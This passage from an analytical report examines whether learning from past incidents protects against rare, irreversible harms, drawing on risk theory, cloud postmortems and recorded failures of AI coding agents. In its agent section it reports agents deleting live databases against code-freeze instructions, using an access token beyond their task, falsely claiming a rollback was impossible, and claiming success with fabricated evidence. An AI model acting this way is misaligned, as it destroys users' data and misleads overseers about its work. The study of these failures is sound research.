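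### The dismal theorem

If records are a poor guide to extreme losses, perhaps a decision-maker should assume the worst. The economist Martin Weitzman formalized this idea in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which argues that under certain conditions the expected loss from a rare catastrophe has no upper limit. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

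Uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes raises the estimated chance of extreme ones. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the chance of one at least six standard deviations worse than average is about 1 in a billion. If economists have to estimate the spread from only nine observations, allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a heavier-tailed one, Student's *t*, and the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. More observations reduce the effect, but no finite number removes it.

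Weitzman also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people become poorer. In a common version, reducing consumption to a tenth makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. Suppose that a catastrophe divides consumption by ten, *k* times over, and that *k* follows the heavy-tailed distribution. Going from *k* = 6 to *k* = 12 makes the outcome at most about a thousand times less probable, but it makes an extra unit of consumption a trillion times as valuable. Weitzman (2011) describes this as a race in the tail between falling probabilities and rising damages. Here the damages rise faster than the probabilities fall, so the expected benefit of saving a little consumption for after the catastrophe is infinite.

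With *k* = 12, people would be living on a trillionth of what they consume now, which nobody could survive. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Besides a heavy tail, it requires the value of extra consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If losses are bounded before that point, the expected loss is finite. Bailey, in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, summarises the objection as being that Weitzman assumes societies would spend unlimited amounts to avoid the danger.

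Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by working out which assumptions about people's preferences keep a cost-benefit analysis from giving an infinite result. The "power utility" that economists often use doesn't prevent this when the distribution has a heavy tail. The infinite result thus depends on how the model values extreme poverty as well as on how likely the catastrophe is. Weitzman replied to his critics that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about the technicalities.

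The idea about uncertainty still holds despite the criticism, and it applies to harm C without any infinities. Suppose an engineer thinks C's rate is equally likely to be 10⁻¹³ or 10⁻⁹. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10⁻¹¹, the rate in the table, but the average is about 50 times as high. The expected loss is then $500 million a day, compared with $10 million if the engineer knew the rate was 10⁻¹¹. Ignorance of a rare harm's rate can therefore be a reason for more concern.

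### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make a different argument, which has four premises:

1. Some losses are ruin, meaning that nothing can recover from them. A gambler who has lost everything can't go on playing.
2. Small risks of ruin add up, so if people keep taking them, ruin eventually becomes almost certain.
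3. The size of a harm depends on how long it lasts, so a permanent harm is infinite.
4. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite. Benefits are finite, so no benefit can justify the risk.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" (Taleb et al., 2014) concludes that anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe. The paper limits this requirement to harm that is both irreversible and systemic, such as human extinction, and leaves local, bounded harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It applies ordinary analysis to small amounts of nuclear power because the damage stays local, but not to genetically modified crops because they can spread uncontrollably.

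The second premise is correct if the risk stays constant. If the risk falls quickly enough, the total may stay small. For example, a risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and halves every year adds up to less than 1 in 5,000 over all time. The argument from ruin is therefore strongest against a practice that people repeat indefinitely without making it safer.

The fourth premise also counts against refusing an action, because refusal can carry some chance of ruin too. A new crop might spread a disease, for example, but it might also prevent a famine that would lead to a devastating war. If both choices have an infinite expected loss, comparing those losses doesn't show which choice is better. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But a new technology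 has no such record, so someone has to judge whether its risk is practically zero. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' group, called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and its biology naive.

The first two premises don't depend on the infinities, and they apply to a single company as well as to the planet. Expected loss is an average over many possible futures, but a company experiences only one. If a loss bankrupts the company in its first year, profits in the other futures can't offset that loss.

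### Probabilities that anyone could make up

A sceptic can object that this kind of argument justifies almost anything. Someone could propose a harm D that would cost $100 trillion and has a rate of 10⁻¹⁴ per call. Its expected loss is $10 million a day, the same as C's. Someone else could propose a loss a thousand times as large at a rate only a hundred times lower, which would outweigh both C and D. No fleet will run long enough to check either rate, so people could change the priorities just by inventing larger disasters.

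Chen and Wang discuss the best-known puzzle of this kind, the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. Most people evidently don't let vast prizes with tiny probabilities decide what they do.

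The objection defeats any ranking that relies only on invented probabilities, including one that puts C at the top only because of the table's figure of 10⁻¹¹. It is weaker when somebody can describe how the harm would happen. An engineer can check whether an agent can restart services and which hospitals depend on them. These checks don't produce a precise rate, but they distinguish C from a disaster that nobody can connect to anything the agents do.

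### When permissions cap the loss

A limit on the largest possible loss can greatly reduce the expected loss. If the St Petersburg casino has only $1 billion to pay out, the expected prize falls from infinity to about $31. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) make the same point about losses in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. Any finite upper limit makes the mean finite, even if all the data look as though they come from a distribution with an infinite mean.

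A company can impose such a limit by restricting an agent's permissions, for example by giving it a payment card with a low limit or access to a single folder that is backed up separately. The following table shows the expected loss per incident for Pareto-distributed losses with a minimum of $10, if permissions hold any loss that would exceed the cap to the cap.

| Cap on one loss | α = 0.7 | α = 1.1 | α = 3 |
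|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $109 | $47 | $15 |
| $1 million | $1,031 | $78 | $15 |
| $100 billion | $33,310 | $100 | $15 |
| None | infinite | $110 | $15 |

A cap makes almost no difference when the tail is light, but it makes a large difference when α is as low as the published estimates for cyber losses. Since nobody knows α for agents, a cap is valuable partly because it makes the value of α matter less.

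A cap also makes a clean record more informative. If a particular harm hasn't occurred in 90 days, it could still happen as often as once every 30 days, by the rule of three. If permissions limit the loss to $10,000 per incident, the expected loss is at most $333 a day, far less than the fleet already loses to overwritten files. With any cap below $300,000, the company can be fairly confident after 90 days that a harm it hasn't seen costs less on average than harm A. If it can afford to pay for the first incident, learning from incidents is a reasonable method for that harm.

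However, capping each agent's losses doesn't cap the total. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Each of its contracts has a maximum payout, but if many contracts cover the same source of risk, one event can trigger them all. Similarly, agents that share a model share its flaws. If 100,000 agents can each lose up to $10,000, a flaw that affects all of them at once could cost $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a single flaw could also affect many companies' agents at once.

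Permissions limit an agent's actions more reliably than they limit the harm those actions can cause. A spending limit doesn't cap the damage from a leaked password. If an agent can only restart one service, but a hospital network depends on that service, a restart could harm patients.

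## What do software postmortems show that fixes after incidents miss?

Companies that run large online services have written postmortems for years, and these can be used to test the coverage claim, that rules learned from frequent small failures don't cover rare large ones. If nearly every incident repeated an earlier one, a company that fixed each cause would soon have dealt with most of its risk. Many incidents do repeat earlier ones, but the postmortems also describe serious failures that nobody could have predicted from the same company's earlier incidents.

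### How often do incidents repeat?

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie et al., 2024) reports on a year of incidents in Transport, a Microsoft email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. Experienced engineers categorized the 653 incidents by root cause, and 163 of them (24.96%) belonged to a new category. Of the incidents that repeated an earlier category, 93.8% did so within 20 days.

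The first figure depends on how finely the engineers divided the causes. One category, code regression, contains 15 incidents, and its listed cause is a bug in the code. The 15 bugs were probably different, and nobody can write a rule against bugs in general. If each bug had its own category, 14 more incidents would count as new and the share would rise to 27%. Another category is much narrower. In all 27 of its incidents, a machine ran out of the ports it needs for network connections, so one fix might deal with all of them.

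The share also depends on when the count starts. If a category counts as new the first time it appears in the data, the year's first incident always counts as new, and so does the first incident with a cause that engineers last saw the year before.

The second figure suggests that incidents often repeat before anyone has fixed the original cause. A network problem led to 22 incidents within a week, and invalid customer settings led to 11 within 15 days. Chen and colleagues' explanations for repeats include unresolved causes, weaknesses that people can exploit again, and reliance on other services that often fail.

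The same figure has a more hopeful explanation. If fixes arrive a few weeks after an incident and work, any repeats will happen before the fix and so be close together. A one-year record also can't show slow repeats, because a cause that returns every two years appears in it at most once and looks new.

With 22 incidents of the network problem in a week, a guardrail with a recurrence threshold of five would have a rule for it in about two days. Two of the ten categories that Chen and colleagues describe in detail have the highest severity grade in the list. In one, which occurred three times in the year, an invalid certificate kept services from creating access tokens. In the other, which occurred twice, attackers ran malicious code. Neither would have reached the threshold. The ten categories are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't establish that severe causes are generally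 rarer.

A second team of Microsoft researchers, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), measured how often incidents repeat by comparing their descriptions. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* covers 101,308 incidents from more than 1,000 services at a large cloud provider. A program turned each incident's title and summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searched for the most similar earlier incident. The best match had a relevance score above 0.8 for 18.8% of incidents and 0.2 or below for 10.7%. The other 70% or so had a partial match.

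These shares aren't comparable with the 25% at Transport, because incidents with similar descriptions can have different causes. Two customers can both report a stuck job when one has a full disk and the other has hit a bug. In both studies, completely unfamiliar incidents are a minority, but too common to ignore.

Both teams built tools that use old incidents to diagnose new ones. RCACopilot, from Chen and colleagues, multiplies an old incident's weight by e^(−0.3*t*), where *t* is the time between the two incidents. If *t* is in days, an incident from ten days ago keeps 5% of its weight and one from a year ago keeps practically none. This suits a service where most repeats come within 20 days. But if a failure returns after three years, the tool would almost certainly miss the one precedent that could help.

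RCACopilot also identifies common causes better than rare ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.766 when every incident counts equally, but 0.533 when every cause counts equally, whether it has two incidents or 27.

### Causes that combine

Giving each incident one category assumes that it has one cause. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues instead looked for every contributing factor. They spent more than four person-years reading the records of 2,051 high-impact incidents in 468 services of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and found about 3.6 factors per incident. More than 75% of the incidents had more than one.

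In one software postmortem, a customer sent a service 60 times as much traffic as it could handle, and the engineer who wrote the postmortem labelled the cause as excessive load. But neither the customer's side nor the service limited the flow of requests, and the code that handled failed requests didn't release the resources they had used. No automatic monitor detected the early symptoms. The team couldn't see its measurements because it kept them on the service that had failed. A fix based only on the label might have added capacity and left all of these weaknesses in place.

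Dogga and colleagues identified 346 kinds of contributing factor, which can form 59,685 pairs. If each incident had four factors, it would contain six pairs, so 2,051 incidents could include at most 12,306 pairs, about a fifth of the total. Many of the remaining pairs could probably never cause an incident together, but that still leaves many possible incidents that are new even though every factor in them is familiar.

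An incident that requires several causes together can also be easier to prevent, because removing one may be enough. Dogga and colleagues point out that a limit on requests, a repair to the code, or a monitor that restarted the service in time would each have prevented the overload. A company that had learned any one of these lessons from a different incident would have avoided this one. Learning from incidents works less well when each factor is harmless by itself, because nothing draws attention to the factors until they coincide.

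The labels are often wrong. Dogga and colleagues checked 1,241 postmortems and found that engineers had chosen an incorrect label in 29% of them. In a larger sample, about 20% of the incidents were labeled "Other". A program that derived rules from such labels would inherit the errors and learn least from the unusual incidents that didn't fit any category.

New kinds of factor kept appearing throughout the study, though less often over time. After about two years, the researchers needed one new category for roughly every 20 incidents. That rate is much lower than the one in four at Transport, partly because the Azure list had been growing for longer and covered hundreds of services. But Azure keeps adding hardware and services that can fail in new ways.

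### Backups that fail when first needed

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used news reports and public postmortems to study why services still fail when they have spare copies of nearly everything. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* covers 597 outages at 32 popular services between 2009 and 2015.

To recover from a failure, a system has to detect it, switch to a backup, and have a backup that works. Each of these went wrong in at least one outage the researchers found. In one, a bug in the monitoring software hid a memory leak. In others, the system failed to start the emergency generators, or the main and backup network devices had the same memory fault, so the backup failed too.

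Ordinary components reveal many of their faults in daily use. A backup mostly sits idle, so waiting for incidents is a very poor way to find its faults. It can be broken for years without causing an incident, and the first one that reveals the fault may be the one in which the company needs the backup. Suppose a backup breaks unnoticed once every two years on average. If engineers test it every month and repair it when necessary, it will be broken about 2% of the time. If nobody tests it, the chance that it is broken after two years is 63%. With two independent backups, the chance that both are broken is below 0.1% with monthly tests and about 40% after two years without them.

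Recovery can also cause damage. When one service came back after an outage, millions of users reconnected at once and brought it down again. In other cases, systems moved traffic from failed servers to healthy ones, which then failed under the extra load.

Outages had much the same kinds of causes in nearly every year of the study. Gunawi and colleagues suggest that old problems may reappear in new forms as software changes. Their data have large gaps, since small outages rarely make the news and 355 of the 597 outages had no known cause. Engineers can learn a lot from this record about failures they can recover from but little about irreversible harm, because only 2% of the recorded effects were data losses and most were interruptions that ended when the service returned.

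### The next change is always new

A postmortem often distinguishes the root cause of an outage from its trigger, the event that set it off. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists the main triggers in a sample of thousands of the company's postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs set off 37% of outages and new configurations another 31%. Changes in users' behaviour came third with 9%, and hardware accounted for only 2%.

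Google's own changes therefore set off about two-thirds of these outages. Each change is new, so a rule against the bug in last week's release does nothing about a different bug in this week's. Upgrades were also the most common known cause in the study by Gunawi and colleagues, at 16%, and some had passed their tests but failed when they interacted with the rest of the live system. The same can happen when a company gives its agents a new model.

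Although each change is different, the fact that changes cause outages is about as well established as anything in these records. A company can act on it without knowing what the next bug will be, by releasing every change to a few machines first, waiting, and continuing only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call this a staged rollout, and they call the first small group the canary. The precaution is general enough to protect against faults nobody has seen before, yet a company could easily have learned it from incidents.

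### What teams actually change

Companies may not learn lessons this general. Pope and Sillito (2026) traced what happened to the recommendations in 477 incident reports that Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, wrote between 2015 and 2024. They compared the resulting changes with a random sample of other changes from the same period.

More than half of the changes after incidents (53.6%) went to one set of files that configures Wikimedia's servers, compared with 11.6% of other changes. They were small, with a median of six lines, and most often adjusted monitoring, alerts, log management or database settings. This fits findings from Azure, where a missing alert was the most common contributing factor, present in 34% of incidents.

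An alert helps with an outage that gets worse over time, because engineers can start repairs sooner. It can also prevent harm if it detects an early symptom. But if engineers get the alert after an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, they can't reverse the loss. If other companies respond to incidents as Wikimedia does, most of their fixes will be better suited to recoverable failures.

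Fixes also took a long time. Wikimedia's engineers completed 72.6% of the tasks that came out of incidents, a higher share than for other tasks, but the median completion time was 68 days, compared with 29 for other tasks. A quarter took more than 447 days. The highest-priority tasks, for which engineers are supposed to drop everything else, had a median of 12 hours, but they made up less than 4% of the total. Some delays came from difficult investigations or a shortage of engineers' time, and in several cases people forgot about the task.

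Zhang and colleagues likewise report that a fix can take weeks or months to reach customers, and give this as one reason faults recur. If Transport's engineers worked at the same pace as Wikimedia's, most repeats would happen well before the fix. This comparison is only rough because the two organisations are so different. Pope and Sillito also followed each change only until it entered the code, so their data don't show whether it prevented any incidents.

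### GitLab's deleted database

Postmortems of individual failures show more closely what a company could have known. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company, which hosts software projects, lost part of its main database. Heavy load had caused a second database, a live copy of the first, to fall behind. To rebuild the copy, engineers emptied its data directory and started a program to transfer the data again. The program hung with no indication of why. One engineer thought leftover files might be the cause and decided to empty the directory again, but ran the command on the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, by which time about 300 gigabytes were gone.

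Several of GitLab's apparent options for recovering the data were unavailable. The live copy was already empty. The daily backups had been failing with an error because the backup program was too old for the database, and the receiving mail server rejected the program's warning emails. GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough.

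The company restored most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for a test. It still lost six hours of changes, affecting about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without that snapshot, it would have lost almost a full day's changes.

The postmortem describes no earlier deletion of this kind at GitLab, so a company learning only from its own incidents would have had no reason to write a rule against it. The failed backups hadn't caused any harm until that evening, so they weren't incidents either. GitLab could have learned from other companies. Less than four months earlier, Gunawi and colleagues had presented their examples of backups that fail when needed.

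Regular backup tests would have revealed the problem without an incident, but nobody was responsible for running them. Afterwards, GitLab began taking hourly snapshots and planned to automate recovery tests and put someone in charge of protecting the data. It decided against making the deletion command safer, because that would protect against only one kind of mistake, not against a damaged disk or the many other ways to lose data.

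GitLab's reasoning seems right. A rule against emptying the directory on the main database would have stopped this accident, but hourly snapshots limit the loss to about an hour of changes whatever the cause, as long as the snapshots survive. Snapshots help only when restoring a copy can undo the harm, so they would not help if an agent sent confidential data to the wrong person.

### Google Cloud's deletion of UniSuper's systems

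UniSuper is an Australian retirement fund with about 615,000 members. In early 2023, Google Cloud set up a private cloud for it, a group of servers reserved for one customer. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), its staff left one field blank in an internal tool. The tool filled in a then-unknown default term of one year, and the system deleted the private cloud when the year ended. UniSuper received no warning because the system warned customers only before deletions they had requested.

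Google Cloud reports that nothing like this had happened there before, and the two companies called the events unprecedented in a joint statement (UniSuper, 2024). The fault had existed for a year without causing harm, so even a very careful study of past incidents would have missed it. Google Cloud had retired the tool in late 2023, months before the deletion, but the one-year term was still running.

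Google Cloud already had general safeguards against such accidents, including advance notice, human involvement and "soft delete", which keeps deleted data for a while so it can be restored. But whether it gave notice depended on who had started the deletion. If the system had sent a warning before every deletion, UniSuper could have objected in time.

Separate backups limited the damage, although accounts differ on how close UniSuper came to losing everything. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that the fund would have lost all its data at Google Cloud without a backup held by another company. Google Cloud says that backups in its own storage service also survived, and credits both sets of backups with speeding up the recovery, which took several days. The private cloud itself spanned two zones, but this didn't help because duplicates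 protect against a broken machine, not against a deletion that can remove all of them.

Google Cloud corrected the default and checked every other private cloud for the same fault. These sensible repairs address only one way a customer can lose its systems. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that on 20 May 2026 Google Cloud took another company, Railway, offline by blocking its account. A rule about blank fields would not have prevented that outage. In both cases, a working copy with a different provider would have given the customer a system to switch to.

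### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends this software new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20.

The missing value caused no trouble for months because the earlier rules of this type all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never needed to read a value there. The rules that CrowdStrike used for testing also had a wildcard in that field. On 19 July 2024, the company released a rule that required a particular value for it. The software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

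The update affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but getting about 99% of the affected software back online took until 29 July.

A clean record had made the company more confident than it should have been. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the success of four earlier rules of the same type as one reason for releasing the one that caused the outage. By the calculation behind the rule of three, four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Many computers had run the four rules, but since they all ran the same ones, the number of computers added little evidence about a fifth rule. None of the four used the faulty part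 of the software.

CrowdStrike could not have learned what to avoid from an earlier failure of this type of rule. A staged rollout would have limited the damage even if nobody knew about the 21st field. If the company had started with 1% of the affected devices and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but not new detection rules, which it treated as configuration data rather than code. Yet new configurations had triggered nearly as many of Google's outages as new programs had. CrowdStrike also had a reason to release rules quickly, since they help customers detect new methods of attack and every hour of delay leaves some customers exposed. A short first stage would probably have been a good compromise, because the crashes began so quickly.

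CrowdStrike's repairs ranged from very narrow to very general. One required a wildcard in the 21st field, which prevents this crash and almost nothing else. Another checks that every type of rule has the right number of inputs, and a third stops the software from reading past the end of its input. The company also introduced staged rollouts for detection rules, which limit the damage from faults that the other repairs would miss.

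### Lessons that carry over

Past incidents still help engineers with new ones that repeat a known kind of cause, as most in the Transport data did. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model, 20 past incidents and asked it to explain a new one. Its explanations scored about 41% higher when the researchers chose the most relevant past incidents than when they chose at random, averaged across six measures of similarity to the engineers' own explanations. They acknowledge that the method struggles with completely new incidents.

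Lessons from incidents at one service can also protect others. The Azure researchers tallied contributing factors and found that many outages in one large organisation involved untested code, and the organisation began requiring tests for all new code. Many other outages occurred because a service didn't limit incoming requests. Microsoft set up a group to build a shared request limiter that every Azure service could use, including those that had never had an overload. This is good evidence against a strong version of the coverage claim, because a lesson from ordinary outages can reach a service before its first bad one.

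How widely a lesson applies depends largely on how general people make it, and in all three cases the company already knew the general precaution. GitLab knew it needed backups but hadn't tested them. Google Cloud warned customers before some deletions, and CrowdStrike released some of its updates in stages. Each company learned from its accident where it had failed to apply a precaution it already used elsewhere.

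Engineers can look for such gaps before anything goes wrong. Engineers at Google Cloud, for example, could have listed every process able to delete a customer's systems and checked which ones sent a warning. This would have taken time and might still have missed the blank field, but it wouldn't have required a customer to lose anything first.

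## What do the recorded failures of AI agents show?

AI agents have deleted live databases, much as GitLab's engineer did. In three widely known cases between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent doing ordinary development work destroyed data that a business depended on.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, as Wang, Alam and colleagues recount in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). The agent's development work used the same database as the live site, so its commands affected real data. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. By Lemkin's account, the agent also wrongly told him that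 a rollback was impossible, but it worked when he tried it.

DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, lost its database on 26 February 2026. Grigorev (2026) describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He managed the course platform with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers and lists what it has built in a state file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. He stopped it and told his agent, Claude Code, to delete only the duplicates.

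While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over his old files. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current list with one that included the live platform. It then proposed a command that removes everything on the list, saying this was the cleaner way to finish, and Grigorev let the command run. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop.

The command removed two and a half years of students' work and every backup that Grigorev could see. Amazon Web Services, his cloud provider, found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. No rule had forbidden the command. The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

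PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with login credentials. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data. A single request destroyed the live volume and its backups, because Railway kept both in the same place.

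The agent had written rules never to guess and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them (git is a program that tracks versions of code).

Accounts of the damage conflict, mostly because people wrote them at different times. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane reported that he had restored a three-month-old backup and that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a 27 April entry in a public incident monitor, lists significant data loss. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. A reply on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, mentions a snapshot, so the Tom's Hardware account is probably right.

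The OECD entry also gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, as does Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. Restoring the database could not undo all of the harm, because on the Saturday morning people had already arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

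### Why the lesson didn't travel

This kind of harm recurred within months, so developers could have learned from it. After the SaaStr deletion, anyone could have written a rule to keep a backup where the agent can't delete it. That rule would have limited the damage at both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. A rule to keep live credentials away from agents might not have protected PocketOS, because Crane didn't know how much access his token gave.

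Grigorev learned quickly and well from a single accident of his own. He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, turned on deletion protection, and stored backups outside Terraform's control. He also set up a nightly test that restores the latest backup and reads from it. He published his account within weeks, but two months after his accident, PocketOS still had its live data and recent backups on one volume.

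Railway had its own warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, when a customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), though nothing there suggests that an AI agent was responsible for the loss. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the company's programming interface was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through the website, however, had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab had already explained this safeguard on the company's blog, but it didn't cover the programming interface, which is what agents use.

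After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay protects a deleted volume but not necessarily the data inside a volume that still exists. Another customer who accidentally deleted a group of tables from a live database asked for the same kind of recovery and was told in a forum reply that the two situations were very different.

Database deletions were common enough across the industry to learn from, but each of these businesses had apparently never had such an accident before the widely reported one.

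### Rules the agents didn't follow

Before the accidents at SaaStr and PocketOS, somebody had already written prohibitions that the agent could read, but no guardrail stopped the command. Faster learning would not have helped much if it had only added another sentence to the agent's instructions.

PocketOS is a mixed case because the agent deleted a storage volume, but the rule it quoted concerns git commands. A guardrail enforcing the rule's exact wording would have allowed the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent treated the rule as covering the deletion and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Its answer is weak evidence of why it acted, since a language model can write a plausible explanation after the fact. Wang and colleagues set aside agents' own accounts for this reason.

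Agents often break explicit instructions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 GitHub problem reports about coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and people confirmed 547 of them as safety failures. The most common kind of failure was an agent violating a constraint or an instruction, which happened in 221 cases (40%).

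Wang and colleagues tested how much a written rule helps. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident as an offline simulation, with a control that lacks only the cause the report blames. In the simulation of the SaaStr deletion, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and running the tests wipes a table in the live database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

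The researchers then took the simulations that each model failed most often and changed one thing at a time. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message lowered this to 67% to 80%. A note after each tool output worked better if it named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests delete the live database. Such a note reduced harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to at most 62% of sessions for the other four models.

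Such a note could make a lesson from a known incident much more effective, but its writer must know about the hazard, so it offers little protection against a harm nobody has thought of. Controls outside the model can be stronger. When a simulated user had to approve risky actions, none of the models caused harm, although GPT-5.6-luna finished fewer of its tasks.

### What the collections count

Individual cases can't show how often agents cause irreversible harm on the first occasion. Several groups have assembled larger collections of cases, but for other purposes.

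For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. They merged duplicates among 602 candidates to obtain 487 records, each with a supporting quotation and checked by a second person. In 184 records, somebody suffered actual harm. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone was hurt. Of the 92 records with no attacker, 87 involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues did not analyze reversibility or financial cost because too few sources reported them.

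The GitHub study grades severity from 1 to 5. It puts 176 failures at level 4 and 150 at level 5, which it defines as "immediate, irreversible harm". In one level 5 case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. In another, an agent set up a database that cost $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data, and the developer discovered it six months later from a $2,400 bill. That loss was not immediate, and most companies could be compensated for it. The 150 cases are serious failures, but only some of them would meet this report's definition of irreversible harm.

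The same bill shows how a recurrence threshold can miss an expensive mistake. Only two of the 547 failures were classed as buying too much computing capacity, so a system that waited for five such failures before making a rule would have had no rule against it.

For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports and compared them with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 and found two that conflicted with their sources. One of the two said an agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Of the 199 incidents they kept, 72 caused harm in actual use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases.

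Researchers sorted the 199 incidents into 38 classes by where the agent was working and why its action caused harm. Each class has a first incident, so at least 38 incidents, or 19%, were the first of their kind in this collection. Fourteen classes contain only one incident. The 19% figure is close to the 25% share of new causes at Microsoft's email service, but both figures depend on how broadly researchers define a kind.

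The classes may also be too broad to produce useful rules. In the simulations, differences between root causes explained only 18% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, while differences between individual simulations explained 75%. Two incidents with the same kind of cause can therefore carry very different risks, and a rule drawn from one may not fit the other. This gives the coverage claim some support.

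In 23 of the 108 simulations, only older or weaker models caused harm, which suggests some progress. One of these simulations reproduces an incident in which an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 of cryptocurrency. The results don't show whether developers learned from these incidents or the models simply became more capable.

### Failures that stay hidden

Even when an incident leaves a detailed record, visible damage may appear long after the mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 complete runs by coding agents on 89 test tasks; 1,184 of the runs failed. A language model drafted notes on each run, and two people checked the notes and marked three points: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

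In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. The median point of no return came around step 12, and the median first visible sign around step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the error and the point of no return was one step, so agents usually had even less time than these figures suggest, although a few had much longer.

In one run, the agent tried to enter a code folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when git returned an error because that folder wasn't a repository. A rule based on that error would address the symptom rather than the mistake made 21 steps earlier.

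A second model monitored the agent by reading the beginning of each run and judging whether the run had already failed beyond recovery. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return, even when it had the task's requirements. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually after it could no longer recover.

Zhao and colleagues ran the tasks in isolated test environments, so failures left tasks unfinished but caused no real losses. They use "unrecoverable" to mean that the agent didn't recover in that run, even if it could have. The models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and newer ones may notice mistakes sooner. The study is evidence about when intervention has to happen, but it can't show how often agents do permanent damage.

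The four collections record the following:

| Collection | Cases | First of their kind | Irreversible | How it records severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
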